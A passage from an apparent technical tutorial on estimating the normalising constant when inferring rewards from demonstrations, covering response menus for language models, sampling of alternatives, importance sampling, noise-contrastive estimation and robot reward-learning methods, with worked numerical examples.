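$$\sum_{y_1} \sum_{y_2} \pi(y_1)\, \pi(y_2 \mid y_1) = \sum_{y_1} \pi(y_1) = 1,$$

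since the inner sum equals 1 for every first token. The same argument works for any fixed length.

When the reward is defined on whole responses, we need the larger sum again. Suppose a student's reply has only two words, each treated as a token, and the reference policy gives the four possible replies the probabilities below. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ |
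|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, tomorrow" | 0.40 | 2 | 2.96 |
| "Sorry, bye" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Busy, tomorrow" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 |
| "Busy, bye" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to $Z = 3.99$. Under the softmax rule with this reference policy, the probability of starting with "Sorry" rises from 0.50 to $3.06/3.99 = 0.77$. Computing even this first-word probability requires the rewards of all four complete replies, unless the learner has another way to know the value of each opening. For replies of 100 tokens, the table would need $10^{511}$ rows.

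Supervised fine-tuning therefore solves the computational problem but not the problem of the unknown menu. Each training step raises the score of the token the expert wrote and lowers the scores of all others, in proportion to their current probabilities. If the expert wrote "sorry", the model becomes less likely to write "apologies" there, whether or not the expert considered that word.

Supervised fine-tuning also produces a policy without a separate reward. Zeng and colleagues explain that inverse reinforcement learning maximises the same likelihood but requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. To check one demonstration against that requirement, the learner must compare it with every possible response.

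### The reward and the penalty are sums over responses too

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually starts with a reward learned from comparisons. Developers then train the language model on the perturbed utility objective with a KL cost: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The expected reward and the divergence are both sums over all responses, so neither can be computed exactly, as Zeng and colleagues note. Developers estimate them by averaging over a sample of responses from the model.

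*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows how rough such an average can be. The standard estimate averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the sampled responses. It is correct on average but varies a lot, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. For example, if the model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the reference policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the true divergence is 0.51, but a single sample gives either −0.59 or 1.61.

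Amini and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that summing over every token in the vocabulary is feasible, while summing over every possible response is not. They still sample responses, but at each step of a sampled response they compute the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly, so only the openings of the responses remain random. The new estimate is also correct on average, and they prove that its variance is never larger than the old one's. When they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, the new estimates were much more stable.

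### Which strings belong to the menu

The figure of $10^{511}$ counts every string of 100 tokens, most of which are gibberish. Whether a learner should include the gibberish depends on the formula. The softmax rule without a reference policy includes every string and weights it by reward alone. This rule also needs a length limit, because otherwise the menu is infinite, and $Z$ is infinite too unless the reward falls fast enough as responses get longer.

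The formula with a reference policy weights each string by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In principle it still includes every string, because an ordinary language model's softmax over the vocabulary never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But the weights are so uneven that a much smaller set of strings carries nearly all the probability.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the size of this smaller set by $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses. This is the number of equally likely strings that would have the same entropy. For responses of $N$ tokens, the $N$th root of $e^H$ is the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices per token. In one series of models that wrote stories, the branching factor was 4.05 before any fine-tuning, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after further training on preferences.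 For 100-token responses, raising these averages to the 100th power gives about $10^{61}$, $10^{37}$ and $10^{34}$ strings.

On science and maths exam questions, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, which corresponds to $10^9$ to $10^{13}$ strings of 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues used sampling settings that favoured likely tokens more strongly for the exams than for the stories, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The branching factor tends to fall as a response goes on, so an average over a long response understates the variety in its first 100 tokens.

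Even with only a few options at each step, the menu can't be shortened to a few top candidates. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of only 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is much less likely, but there are 131,784 of them, and their combined probability is 53%.

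Ignoring strings that the reference policy hardly ever writes is also riskier for $Z$ than for sampling, because a high reward can offset a low probability. If the rewards span a range of $R$ and the ignored strings have a total reference probability of $\delta$, their share of $Z$ can be as large as roughly $\delta\, e^{R/\beta}$. For a range of $10\beta$, a learner can ignore strings with a total probability of at most about 1 in 2.2 million if it must miss no more than 1% of $Z$.

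### Menus cut down by the sampler

Most systems discard unlikely tokens at every step and sample from the rest. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as pruning the tree of possible responses. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most likely token's probability.

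Suppose the five most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.28, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.02. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps two of them, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps three, and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps four. The sampler then divides the kept probabilities by their sum, so each step has its own normalising constant, computed over only a few tokens.

Truncation shortens the menu because discarded tokens have a probability of exactly zero. With $k = 10$, there are still $10^{100}$ strings of 100 tokens, far too many to list. Li and colleagues' method writes distinct responses one after another, starting new ones from the most likely unexplored branches. With strict thresholds, a small model answering school maths problems sometimes ran out of branches before it had written 32 responses, although the method also abandons branches that begin to repeat earlier text. For narrow questions and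 strict truncation, someone could therefore list the remaining menu and sum over it exactly.

A truncated menu suits responses that the same sampler produced. It suits a human expert's responses poorly, because the expert may use a word that the sampler would have discarded. The expert's reply is then outside the assumed menu and has zero probability under any reward.

Rescaling the surviving tokens' probabilities at each step also gives different string probabilities from removing the discarded strings and rescaling once at the end. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be A or B, and the tokens that survive at the second step hold 90% of the probability after A and 60% after B. The sampler still starts with A half the time, but rescaling once at the end would give A a probability of $0.45/0.75 = 0.6$. A learner that uses the model's original probabilities in $Z$ and only leaves out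 the discarded strings therefore has the wrong probabilities for the sampler.

The table compares these menus for a response of 100 tokens.

| Menu | Size | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Every string, equally weighted | $10^{511}$ | Softmax rule without a reference policy |
| Every string, weighted by the reference policy | $10^{511}$, with an effective size of about $10^{37}$ for stories after supervised fine-tuning | Softmax rule with a reference policy, and the RLHF objective |
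| Strings left by top-k sampling, $k = 10$ | $10^{100}$ | Responses from a model that samples this way |
| Replies that the writer thought of | Unknown | Demonstrations as evidence of what a person prefers |

### Many wordings of one answer

The sizes above are counts of strings, but a person who answers an email is usually choosing what to say as well as how to phrase it. Suppose the student can apologise, with reward 1, or make an excuse, with reward 0, and let $\beta = 1$. Under the softmax rule, the student apologises 73% of the time. The learner instead assumes a menu of equally weighted strings, in which the apology has one wording and the excuse has several.

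| Wordings of the excuse | Apology's share of $Z$ at the true rewards | Reward gap that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5.61 |

If an answer has $n$ equally good wordings, they contribute $n e^{r/\beta}$ to $Z$, as much as a single wording with reward $r + \beta \log n$. When the student rarely picks any of the hundred excuses, the learner infers that excuses must be very bad, even though the student turned down only one idea in a hundred different wordings.

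This effect is largest for long answers. A reply with ten places where either of two synonyms would fit has 1,024 wordings, which is equivalent to an extra reward of $6.9\beta$. An expert who writes a short reply will seem to strongly prefer brevity, because the assumed menu contains many more long strings than short ones.

A reference policy can remove this bias. If it gives the excuse a total probability of 0.5, ten wordings with 0.05 each contribute as much to $Z$ as one wording with 0.5. The learner then relies on the reference policy for how often this writer would make an excuse by default. That probability comes from the model's training text and may not fit the writer at all.

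The menu can contain duplicates because two replies with identical text can be made of different tokens. A model could write "learning" as one token, as "learn" and "ing", or letter by letter. If every piece were in the vocabulary, there would be 128 ways to split the word. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the text's length. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) leaves out the unusual splits for this reason. It also notes that earlier papers disagree about whether those splits hold a negligible share of the probability.

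### How much of the menu sampling reaches

*Coverage* has two meanings, which give very different estimates of how much a sample contains. Li and colleagues define it as the total probability of the distinct responses in a sample. New samples add less and less to this total because more of them repeat earlier responses. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines it as the share of valid answers that a model produces. A model that nearly always gives the same answer can score close to 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

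Kirsten and colleagues gave ten models prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist. They compared the people in the stories with Wikipedia's list for each profession. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on each list. In ten samples from one prompt, a model produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. When the researchers asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, ten samples contained only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200.

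More random sampling did not expand coverage much. Repeatedly asking for a new answer while ruling out the previous ones worked better. In the most extreme case, ordinary sampling found only about 1% as many answers as this probing did. But in 22% of probing rounds, the models added no new valid name, mostly because they repeated one that the prompt had excluded. The percentages are approximate because Wikipedia's lists are incomplete.

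Asking a model for originality does not guarantee variety either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers asked models to pick novel combinations of research ideas. Claude included sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, in 43% of its combinations, and Gemini did so in 26%.

When no list of valid answers exists, the sample itself gives some idea of what is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews, takes the share of samples that occur exactly once as the probability that the next sample will be new. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a related formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has not yet found:

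$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1 (f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)},$$

where $S$ is the number of different items seen so far, $f_1$ the number seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. The result $\hat{N}$ is a low estimate of the total.

The size of the menu depends on which replies count as the same item. Suppose a model writes ten replies to the professor, all worded differently. Seven apologise and offer a new date, two ask for a meeting, and one asks to drop the assignment. If every distinct wording is a separate item, each occurs once, so the next reply is almost certain to be new and the formula estimates at least 55 possible replies. If replies that give the same answer count as one item, there are three items, and only the request to drop the assignment occurs once. The chance that the next reply gives a new answer is then about 10%, and the formula estimates three possible answers in total.

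Ten samples are too few for these numbers to be reliable. The error guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* requires about 10,000 independent samples to put the Good-Turing estimate within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. As Spangher and colleagues point out for their own method, such estimates also cover only what the same sampling process could still find. They miss any option the process would never produce, even though a human writer might have had that option in mind.

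### What a person could have thought of

Sometimes the menu behind a demonstration is small and known. For much of Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data, Meta had a model write between 10 and 30 responses to a prompt and used a reward model to pick the best one. Anyone who kept the rejected responses could quickly sum over the whole menu. But the choice would be evidence about the reward model's scores, which may differ from what people want.

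Time sets a rough upper limit on how many replies a human expert can consider. Someone who thought of a complete new reply every second for an hour would consider 3,600, far fewer than the $10^{37}$ strings in the effective menu for stories. The measurements of language models do not show how many replies people think of, and a realistic number for a routine email may be two or three.

That limit assumes that the expert compares complete replies, but people also choose as they write. An expert who weighed three phrasings at each of 20 points could write $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, different replies, and would see almost none of them in full. Twenty menus of three phrasings describe this expert better than one menu of billions of replies, but the finished email does not show where the 20 points were or which phrasings the expert turned down.

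## Estimating the normalising constant from a sample of options

A learner that knows the menu but cannot sum over all its options can use a sample of them instead. Economists have done this since the 1970s, when they wanted to model how people choose a home but a city had too many dwellings to list.

### Estimating a reward from part of the menu

The main result, from McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), is that a learner can estimate the reward from a subset of the options if choices follow the softmax rule. This works because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that leaving some options out does not change the ratios between the choice probabilities of the others. Those ratios contain the information about the reward.

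In the café example, small, medium and large cups have a feature of 0, 1 and 2, the customer's $\theta$ is 1 and $\beta = 1$. This time the café has all three sizes, so the customer buys them with probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Suppose the learner leaves the large cup out of the assumed menu and discards every purchase of a large cup. Medium cups then make up $0.245/0.335 = 73.1\%$ of the remaining purchases. This equals $\sigma(1)$, so the learner correctly estimates $\theta = 1$.

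When the café had run out of large cups, the same 73.1% led the learner to estimate $\theta$ as −0.41, because it had included an option that the customer lacked. Leaving out an option that the customer had, as the learner does here, only reduces the amount of usable data. Of 1,000 purchases, 335 remain, and the standard error of the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.12.

To avoid discarding purchases, the learner can build a separate subset for each purchase, containing the chosen option and one or more others drawn at random. With one other option, each purchase becomes a pairwise comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model applies.

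The learner needs a correction if it draws some options more often than others. Write $q(D \mid i)$ for the probability that it draws the subset $D$ when the person chose $i$. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out a short derivation from Bayes' rule:

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{q(D \mid i)\, P(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} q(D \mid j)\, P(j)} = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta + \log q(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{r_j/\beta + \log q(D \mid j)}}.$$

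The sum covers only the options in $D$, because $D$ always contains the choice. The full normalising constant divides both $P(i)$ and $P(j)$, so it cancels in their ratio. The only other requirement is that, for every option in $D$, the learner could have drawn $D$ if the person had chosen that option.

Suppose the café learner pairs each purchase with one other cup. When the customer buys a small or medium cup, the learner pairs it with the large one 90% of the time. When the customer buys a large cup, the learner picks each of the other two half the time. In pairs of medium and large, the customer will have bought the large cup $2.72 \times 0.5/0.9 = 1.51$ times as often as the medium one. Without a correction, the learner would estimate $\theta = \log 1.51 = 0.41$. The correction adds $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ and restores the true value of 1. If the learner picks all the other cups with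 equal probability, the corrections are equal and cancel.

Sampling every option with equal probability is simple but can be wasteful. People usually shop close to home, so a random sample of a country's shops would be almost entirely places a given customer would never visit. Drawing likely options more often gives more informative subsets. Dekker and Bansal cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the menu, which is infeasible when the menu contains $10^{511}$ strings.

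### When a subset gives the wrong answer

The method fails if IIA is false. The commuter who has two buses that differ only in their paint splits the bus mornings between them, and over 1,000 mornings takes the train 665 times and each bus about 122 times. A learner that knows the buses are duplicates can recover the reward gap of 1 between train and bus from the full menu. If it drops the second bus and the mornings spent on it, it compares 665 train journeys with about 122 on the old bus and estimates the gap as 1.69.

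Large menus make such duplicates likely. McFadden mentions similar dwellings in the same community, and Guevara and Ben-Akiva make the same point about dwellings close to each other. Later work extends McFadden's result to models that allow for similar options, but these models need further corrections. A language model's menu is full of paraphrases, so applying the result to it requires caution.

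The method also fails if the chooser did not have the sampled options. Crawford and colleagues, who studied unknown menus in consumer data, wrote that any subset of the true menu gives correct estimates with enough data. Guevara objects that this holds only when the corrections are equal or the learner includes them. Guevara's later paper, *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), adds that researchers sometimes confuse sampling from a known menu with not knowing the menu.

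Guevara simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 out of 100 options, then estimated the ratio of two preference weights. The error was 0.77% when the estimate used each person's true menu and 32% when it assumed that everyone considered all 100 options. A third approach limited each person's menu to the options they had chosen on earlier occasions, since a past choice proves that the option was available.

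| Past choices per person | Error if the options never change | Error if the options' features change each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6% | −13% |
| 10 | 1.8% | −8.8% |
| 20 | 0.78% | −4.8% |
| 40 | 0.77% | −1.0% |

In the middle column, none of the errors differs significantly from zero. The last column improves mainly because people eventually choose nearly everything they consider. After 40 choices, 75% had picked all ten options at least once.

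Even when the options stayed the same, only the ratio was estimated correctly. With five past choices, the average estimate of a true weight of 0.5 was 0.185, which makes people look almost three times as random as they were. A reward learner could still rank the options but would get $\beta$ wrong. The approach also doesn't help with an expert who answers each email only once.

### Estimating $Z$ by importance sampling

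A learner can also use a sample to estimate $Z$ directly. With a reference policy, the normalising constant is an average:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The learner can therefore draw responses from the reference policy and average $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. If it draws from another policy $q$ instead, it has to multiply each term by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q(y)$, a method called *importance sampling*. Either way, the estimate $\hat Z$ is correct on average, as long as $q$ can produce every response the reference policy can.

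The log-likelihood contains $\log Z$, and the logarithm of $\hat Z$ is too low on average. Suppose $\hat Z$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that its average is the true value of 2. The logarithms of 1 and 3 average 0.55, but the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. The same happens with any estimate that varies, because the logarithm curve flattens as it rises.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) notes that large overestimates are rare. The probability that $\log \hat Z$ exceeds $\log Z$ by more than $b$ is below $e^{-b}$, which is about 5% for $b = 3$. This bound does not apply to underestimates. When $\hat Z$ is too low, the learner overestimates the probability of whatever the person chose, so a bad reward can appear to explain the choice well.

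### Why rare good responses dominate

Suppose the reference policy generates one response with probability 1 in 10,000, and that response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, its term in the sum is $0.0001 \times e^{20} \approx 48{,}517$ and the others together contribute 0.9999, so $Z$ is about 48,500.

A sample of 1,000 responses misses the good one 90% of the time. Every sampled term is then $e^0 = 1$, so the estimate is exactly 1. In 9% of samples the good response turns up once and the estimate is about 485,000, ten times too high. These rare overestimates make the average of $\hat Z$ correct, but the average of $\log \hat Z$ is 1.25 instead of 10.79.

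The size of the problem depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $Z$ | Probability that the chooser picks the good response | Estimate in 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0002 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.015 | 0.015 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 48,518 | 0.99998 | 1 |

The missing response hardly matters at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the chooser would pick it almost every time, yet the sample usually misses it. If an expert writes some other response, that is strong evidence against this reward, which gives all other responses combined a probability of about 1 in 48,500. A learner that estimates $Z$ as 1 fails to account for this evidence.

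The learner can't detect this problem from the sample either, because all 1,000 terms are equal, so their variance is zero and the estimate looks perfect. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) criticise the common practice of using the sample variance to check whether an estimate has converged in *The sample size required in importance sampling*.

They also show how many samples the learner needs. If the logarithms of the importance weights cluster around their average, the number is roughly

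$$\exp\big(\text{KL divergence from the chooser's policy to the sampler}\big).$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that far fewer samples than this give a bad estimate with high probability. Their proof uses the normalising constant, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the example, the divergence is 9.21 and its exponential is about 10,000.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that does not require the logarithms to cluster. The number of samples has to be much larger than the ratio of a response's probability under the chooser's policy to its probability under the sampler, for a response that the chooser would typically pick. The paper is about the probabilities of rare events, but its proof relies only on these ratios averaging one under the sampler, so it also covers $Z$. The good response has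 a ratio of about 10,000. A learner needs some 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about a million to estimate $Z$ to within 10%.

A few samples can be enough even when the menu is very large. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths across a grid of 100 by 100 steps that only go up or right. There are $9 \times 10^{58}$ such paths, but a sampler that picks a direction at random at each step needs only on the order of ten samples to estimate their number. So few are enough because the sampler chooses all paths almost equally often.

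When the options are text, small differences at each token add up. If the chooser's policy diverges from the sampler by 0.5 nats per token, the total over 100 tokens is 50 nats, and the learner would need about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, samples. A sampler closer to the chooser's policy needs fewer. The ideal sampler is that policy itself, because every weighted term then equals $Z$ and one sample is enough, but computing its probabilities requires $Z$. Some methods therefore train a sampler together with the reward. Another method replaces rewards with their quantiles so that $Z$ is known in advance.

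### Telling real choices from sampled ones

*Noise-contrastive estimation* avoids estimating $Z$. The learner mixes each real choice with $K$ options drawn from a known noise distribution $q$, and trains the reward to pick out the real one. Let $y_0$ be the real choice and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ the noise. For the softmax rule without a reference policy, the learner maximises the average of

$$\log \frac{e^{r(y_0)/\beta}/q(y_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{r(y_k)/\beta}/q(y_k)}.$$

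This works because the unknown $Z$ is the same for every option and so cancels. If the $K + 1$ options arrive in random order, the probability that a given option is the real choice is proportional to its probability under the chooser's policy divided by its probability under $q$, which is McFadden's corrected formula again. When the learner draws rivals with replacement, the correction in Guevara's note is the number of times an option occurs divided by its sampling probability, and it leads to the same estimate.

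Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, call this the ranking version, and machine learning libraries offer it as *sampled softmax*. They prove that with enough real choices it recovers the true choice probabilities for any $K$, even $K = 1$, whereas the bias of a gradient based on importance sampling vanishes only as $K$ goes to infinity. The ranking version's probabilities also never exceed 1, because its sum always includes the real choice. In the example above, a learner that estimates $Z$ as 1 would give the rare good response a "probability" of 48,517.

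The guarantee holds only if the choices follow the softmax rule for some reward that the learner can represent, and $q$ gives every option a positive probability. The data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

A second version classifies each option separately as a real choice or noise. It replaces $\log Z$ with a number $\gamma$ that the learner fits along with the reward. This requires $Z$ to be the same for every prompt, or a reward flexible enough to make it so. Ma and Collins give an example where neither condition holds, with two prompts and two responses to each. The values of $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1 and 3 for the first prompt, and 3 and 3 for the second, so $Z$ is 4 for the first and 6 for the second. The model has one parameter for the response with value 1 and another shared by the three responses with value 3. On the first prompt the true odds are 1 to 3, but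 the second version estimates 3 to 7, however much data it has and whatever $K$ is.

In practice, neural networks are often flexible enough. Ma and Collins trained models to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured *perplexity*, where lower is better. Their largest model scored 78.4 with the full sum over the vocabulary. With 200 noise words per real word, the ranking version scored 79.3 and the yes-or-no version 76.0. With 1,600 noise words, the scores were 77.5 and 75.9. Sampling therefore raised perplexity only slightly or not at all, but a menu of single words is tiny compared with a menu of whole responses.

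For whole responses, the choice of noise matters much more. Random strings of tokens satisfy the conditions, but the learner could easily tell them from an expert's reply by spelling alone, so it would need an enormous number of them to learn anything about which replies people prefer. Samples from the reference policy are harder to tell apart from the expert's reply. If the chooser follows the softmax rule with that reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $q$ cancel, leaving a plain softmax over the rewards of the sampled responses. With $K = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the expert's reply as the winner and the model's reply as the loser.

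Noise-contrastive estimation does not help with an unknown menu, because it treats every noise option as something the chooser could have picked. In the earlier example, the café has run out of large cups. If the learner pairs each purchase with one cup drawn uniformly at random from all three sizes, its estimate of $\theta$ converges to −0.61 with unlimited data, which is even further from the true value of 1 than the −0.41 from the full sum.

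### A hand-built menu of sentences

Researchers can also write or collect the alternatives themselves. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) did this for a game about booking flights. One player had a hidden reward over eight features of a flight, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted in words. The other player had to book it. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" when they could have asked for "the expensive flight", the airline probably matters more to them than the price. Inferring this requires a menu of things the person could have said.

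The researchers built this menu from the 2,568 messages that players had written, keeping only those with up to about eight words and no digits. The probability of a message given a reward was then a softmax over this menu. During training they used a smaller menu, made up of the other messages in the same batch of 32 and up to four altered copies of the real message. A copy might replace "jetblue" with "delta". A random message from the batch may differ from the real one in many ways, but an altered copy like this forces the model to learn how the airline's name relates to the reward.

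The inferred rewards were tested on new sets of three flights, where guessing would find the best flight a third of the time. The full model, which considered both which flight a message referred to and what its words implied about the reward, was right 59.1% of the time. A version that considered only what the words implied about the reward scored 57.8%. Two versions that went straight from message to reward, without a softmax over alternative messages, scored 53.6% and 52.7%, so even a rough menu of messages improved accuracy.

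The menu was rough because it excluded the messages of several sentences that some players wrote about airlines and stopovers, but it was plausible because every message on it came from someone playing the same game. Replies that other people wrote to similar emails could serve as the menu for the student's message to the professor. They would show what people in that situation tend to write, but not what this particular expert considered.

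### Four ways for a robot to handle $Z$

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) compares the main shortcuts used in robotics. The robot learns from whole trajectories and keeps a belief over many possible rewards, so it needs $Z(\theta)$ for each reward $\theta$ it considers.

In their running example, a person shows a robot the angle $s$ at which to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to $\pi/2$ (vertical). The robot considers two rewards equally likely. One is $-5(s + 1)$, which is highest for a horizontal cup, and the other is $-(\pi/2 - s)$, which is highest for a vertical cup. Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and has a rationality of 1.

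| Method | What the robot uses for $Z(\theta)$ | Belief that the person wants the cup horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | the full integral over angles | 0.95 |
| Ignore | 1 for every reward | 0.03 |
| Sample | average of $e^{\text{rationality} \times \text{reward}}$ over random angles | approaches 0.95 with more samples |
| Maximum | the largest value of $e^{\text{rationality} \times \text{reward}}$ | 0.83 |
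| Double Metropolis-Hastings | nothing, because $Z$ cancels | approaches 0.95 with more steps |

**Ignoring $Z$** gives the wrong answer here. The first reward is never higher than −5, even for a perfectly horizontal cup, while the second gives that cup −1.57. The second reward therefore looks better if the robot ignores that a vertical cup would have scored 0 under it. Ignoring $Z$ is safe only if $Z$ is the same for every reward. Hoegerman and Losey state that for linear rewards with fixed-length weights, this requires the trajectories' features to form a sphere around zero. That is slightly too strict, since a solid ball evenly filled with features would also work. Real tasks rarely have this symmetry.

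Sampling converges to the true normalising constant if the robot draws trajectories evenly from everything the person could have done. It can miss good trajectories when they are rare, so it works best when the person chooses fairly randomly and no single trajectory accounts for most of the constant.

**The maximum** is a good substitute when the person nearly always chooses the best trajectory, because one term then makes up most of the sum. Hoegerman and Losey prove that as rationality grows without limit, the resulting belief becomes correct and is at least as accurate as the one from sampling. In the cup example, sampling ten angles was better than the maximum at a rationality of 0.5 and worse at high rationality. The rationality at which the maximum becomes better depends on the task, and the maximum can be difficult to find.

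**Double Metropolis-Hastings** builds on a standard method for exploring a belief by a random walk. At each step the robot proposes a new reward $\theta'$ near the current $\theta$ and moves there with a probability that depends on how much better $\theta'$ explains the demonstration $\xi$. The comparison normally contains $Z(\theta)/Z(\theta')$. To get rid of this factor, the robot generates an artificial demonstration $\xi'$, a trajectory that a person with reward $\theta'$ might have shown. It then moves with probability

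$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\theta')\, P(\xi \mid \theta')\, P(\xi' \mid \theta)}{P(\theta)\, P(\xi \mid \theta)\, P(\xi' \mid \theta')}\right).$$

Each normalising constant now appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. Generating $\xi'$ does not require $Z$ either. The robot starts from a human demonstration, makes small random changes and accepts or rejects each one by comparing rewards.

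Suppose the robot believes that the person wants a vertical cup and considers switching to horizontal. The real demonstration scores 3.43 lower under the new reward, so without a correction the robot would switch with probability $e^{-3.43} = 0.03$. Suppose the artificial demonstration is an angle of 0.2, a typical choice for someone who wants the cup horizontal. Its score drops even more under the new reward, by 4.63. This larger drop indicates that the low scores come from the scale of the reward rather than a poor fit, so the robot switches with certainty. If it instead considered switching from horizontal to vertical, with an artificial angle of 1, it would switch with probability 0.0025.

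### Results with simulated and real people

Hoegerman and Losey tested the four methods on three simulated tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. For each task they simulated 100 people with random rewards over two features, and each person gave three demonstrations. They did this for both noisy people, with a rationality of 5, and consistent people, with a rationality of 25. In every case, ignoring $Z$ produced the largest errors in the estimated reward and double Metropolis-Hastings produced the smallest. In the cup example, double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of steps.

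Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks by pushing it to correct its motion. Each person first watched the ideal motion, so the researchers knew the reward they were trying to teach. People often used one correction to fix mistakes in the previous one, and the robot made smaller errors when it treated the whole series of corrections as a single choice. With that model, double Metropolis-Hastings led to lower error and regret than each of the other three methods ($p < 0.001$).

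This is good evidence that a better treatment of $Z$ improves the inferred reward, at least for rewards with two to four features. The theoretical case for the winning method is weaker than it looks. When there are several real demonstrations, the published algorithm generates only one artificial demonstration and counts it once for each real one. The constants still cancel, but the proof that the random walk ends up at the correct belief requires a separate artificial demonstration for each real one.

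Sampling, taking the maximum and double Metropolis-Hastings also assume that the robot knows which trajectories were possible. The simulated people chose from exactly that set, so the experiments tested the computational problem but not the problem of an unknown menu. If a real person could not have produced the artificial demonstration, the robot compares their choice with an option they never had.

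For a language model, the artificial demonstration would be a response from a policy that suits the proposed reward. Small random changes to the expert's reply might take a very long time to produce a rare but much better response. It is more practical to train a language model to write such responses and update it as the reward changes.

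## Using the model's own responses as the rejected options

A learner can avoid computing the sum in $Z$ by training a policy to write responses with a high reward. As the policy improves, its score on the perturbed utility objective gets closer to $\beta \log Z$.

### A trained policy in place of the sum

For a given reward, the normalising constant satisfies

$$\log Z = \max_{\pi} \left\{ \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right\}.$$

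The formula follows from the same rearrangement that showed that the softmax rule with a reference policy is optimal. If $\pi^*$ is that optimal policy, the expression in braces equals $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. A suboptimal policy therefore gives a value below $\log Z$ by exactly its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

The student's four two-word replies illustrate the size of the shortfall. They had reference probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, and rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, $\log Z = 1.38$.

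| Policy | Expected reward | Divergence from reference | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Partly trained (0.60, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10) | 1.45 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.05 |
| Always the best reply | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Optimal policy | 1.65 | 0.27 | 1.38 | 0 |

Both parts of the score are averages over the policy's own responses, so the learner can estimate them by sampling from the policy, without knowing what else is on the menu.

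A score that is too low makes the demonstration look more probable than it is, just as an underestimate from a fixed sample does. In the earlier example, the reward makes one response in 10,000 far better than all others, and $\log Z = 10.79$. A policy that has never found this response scores 0. Reinforcement learning can make the response common once the policy has found it, but until then the trained policy is no better than a fixed sample.

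### The alternating procedure

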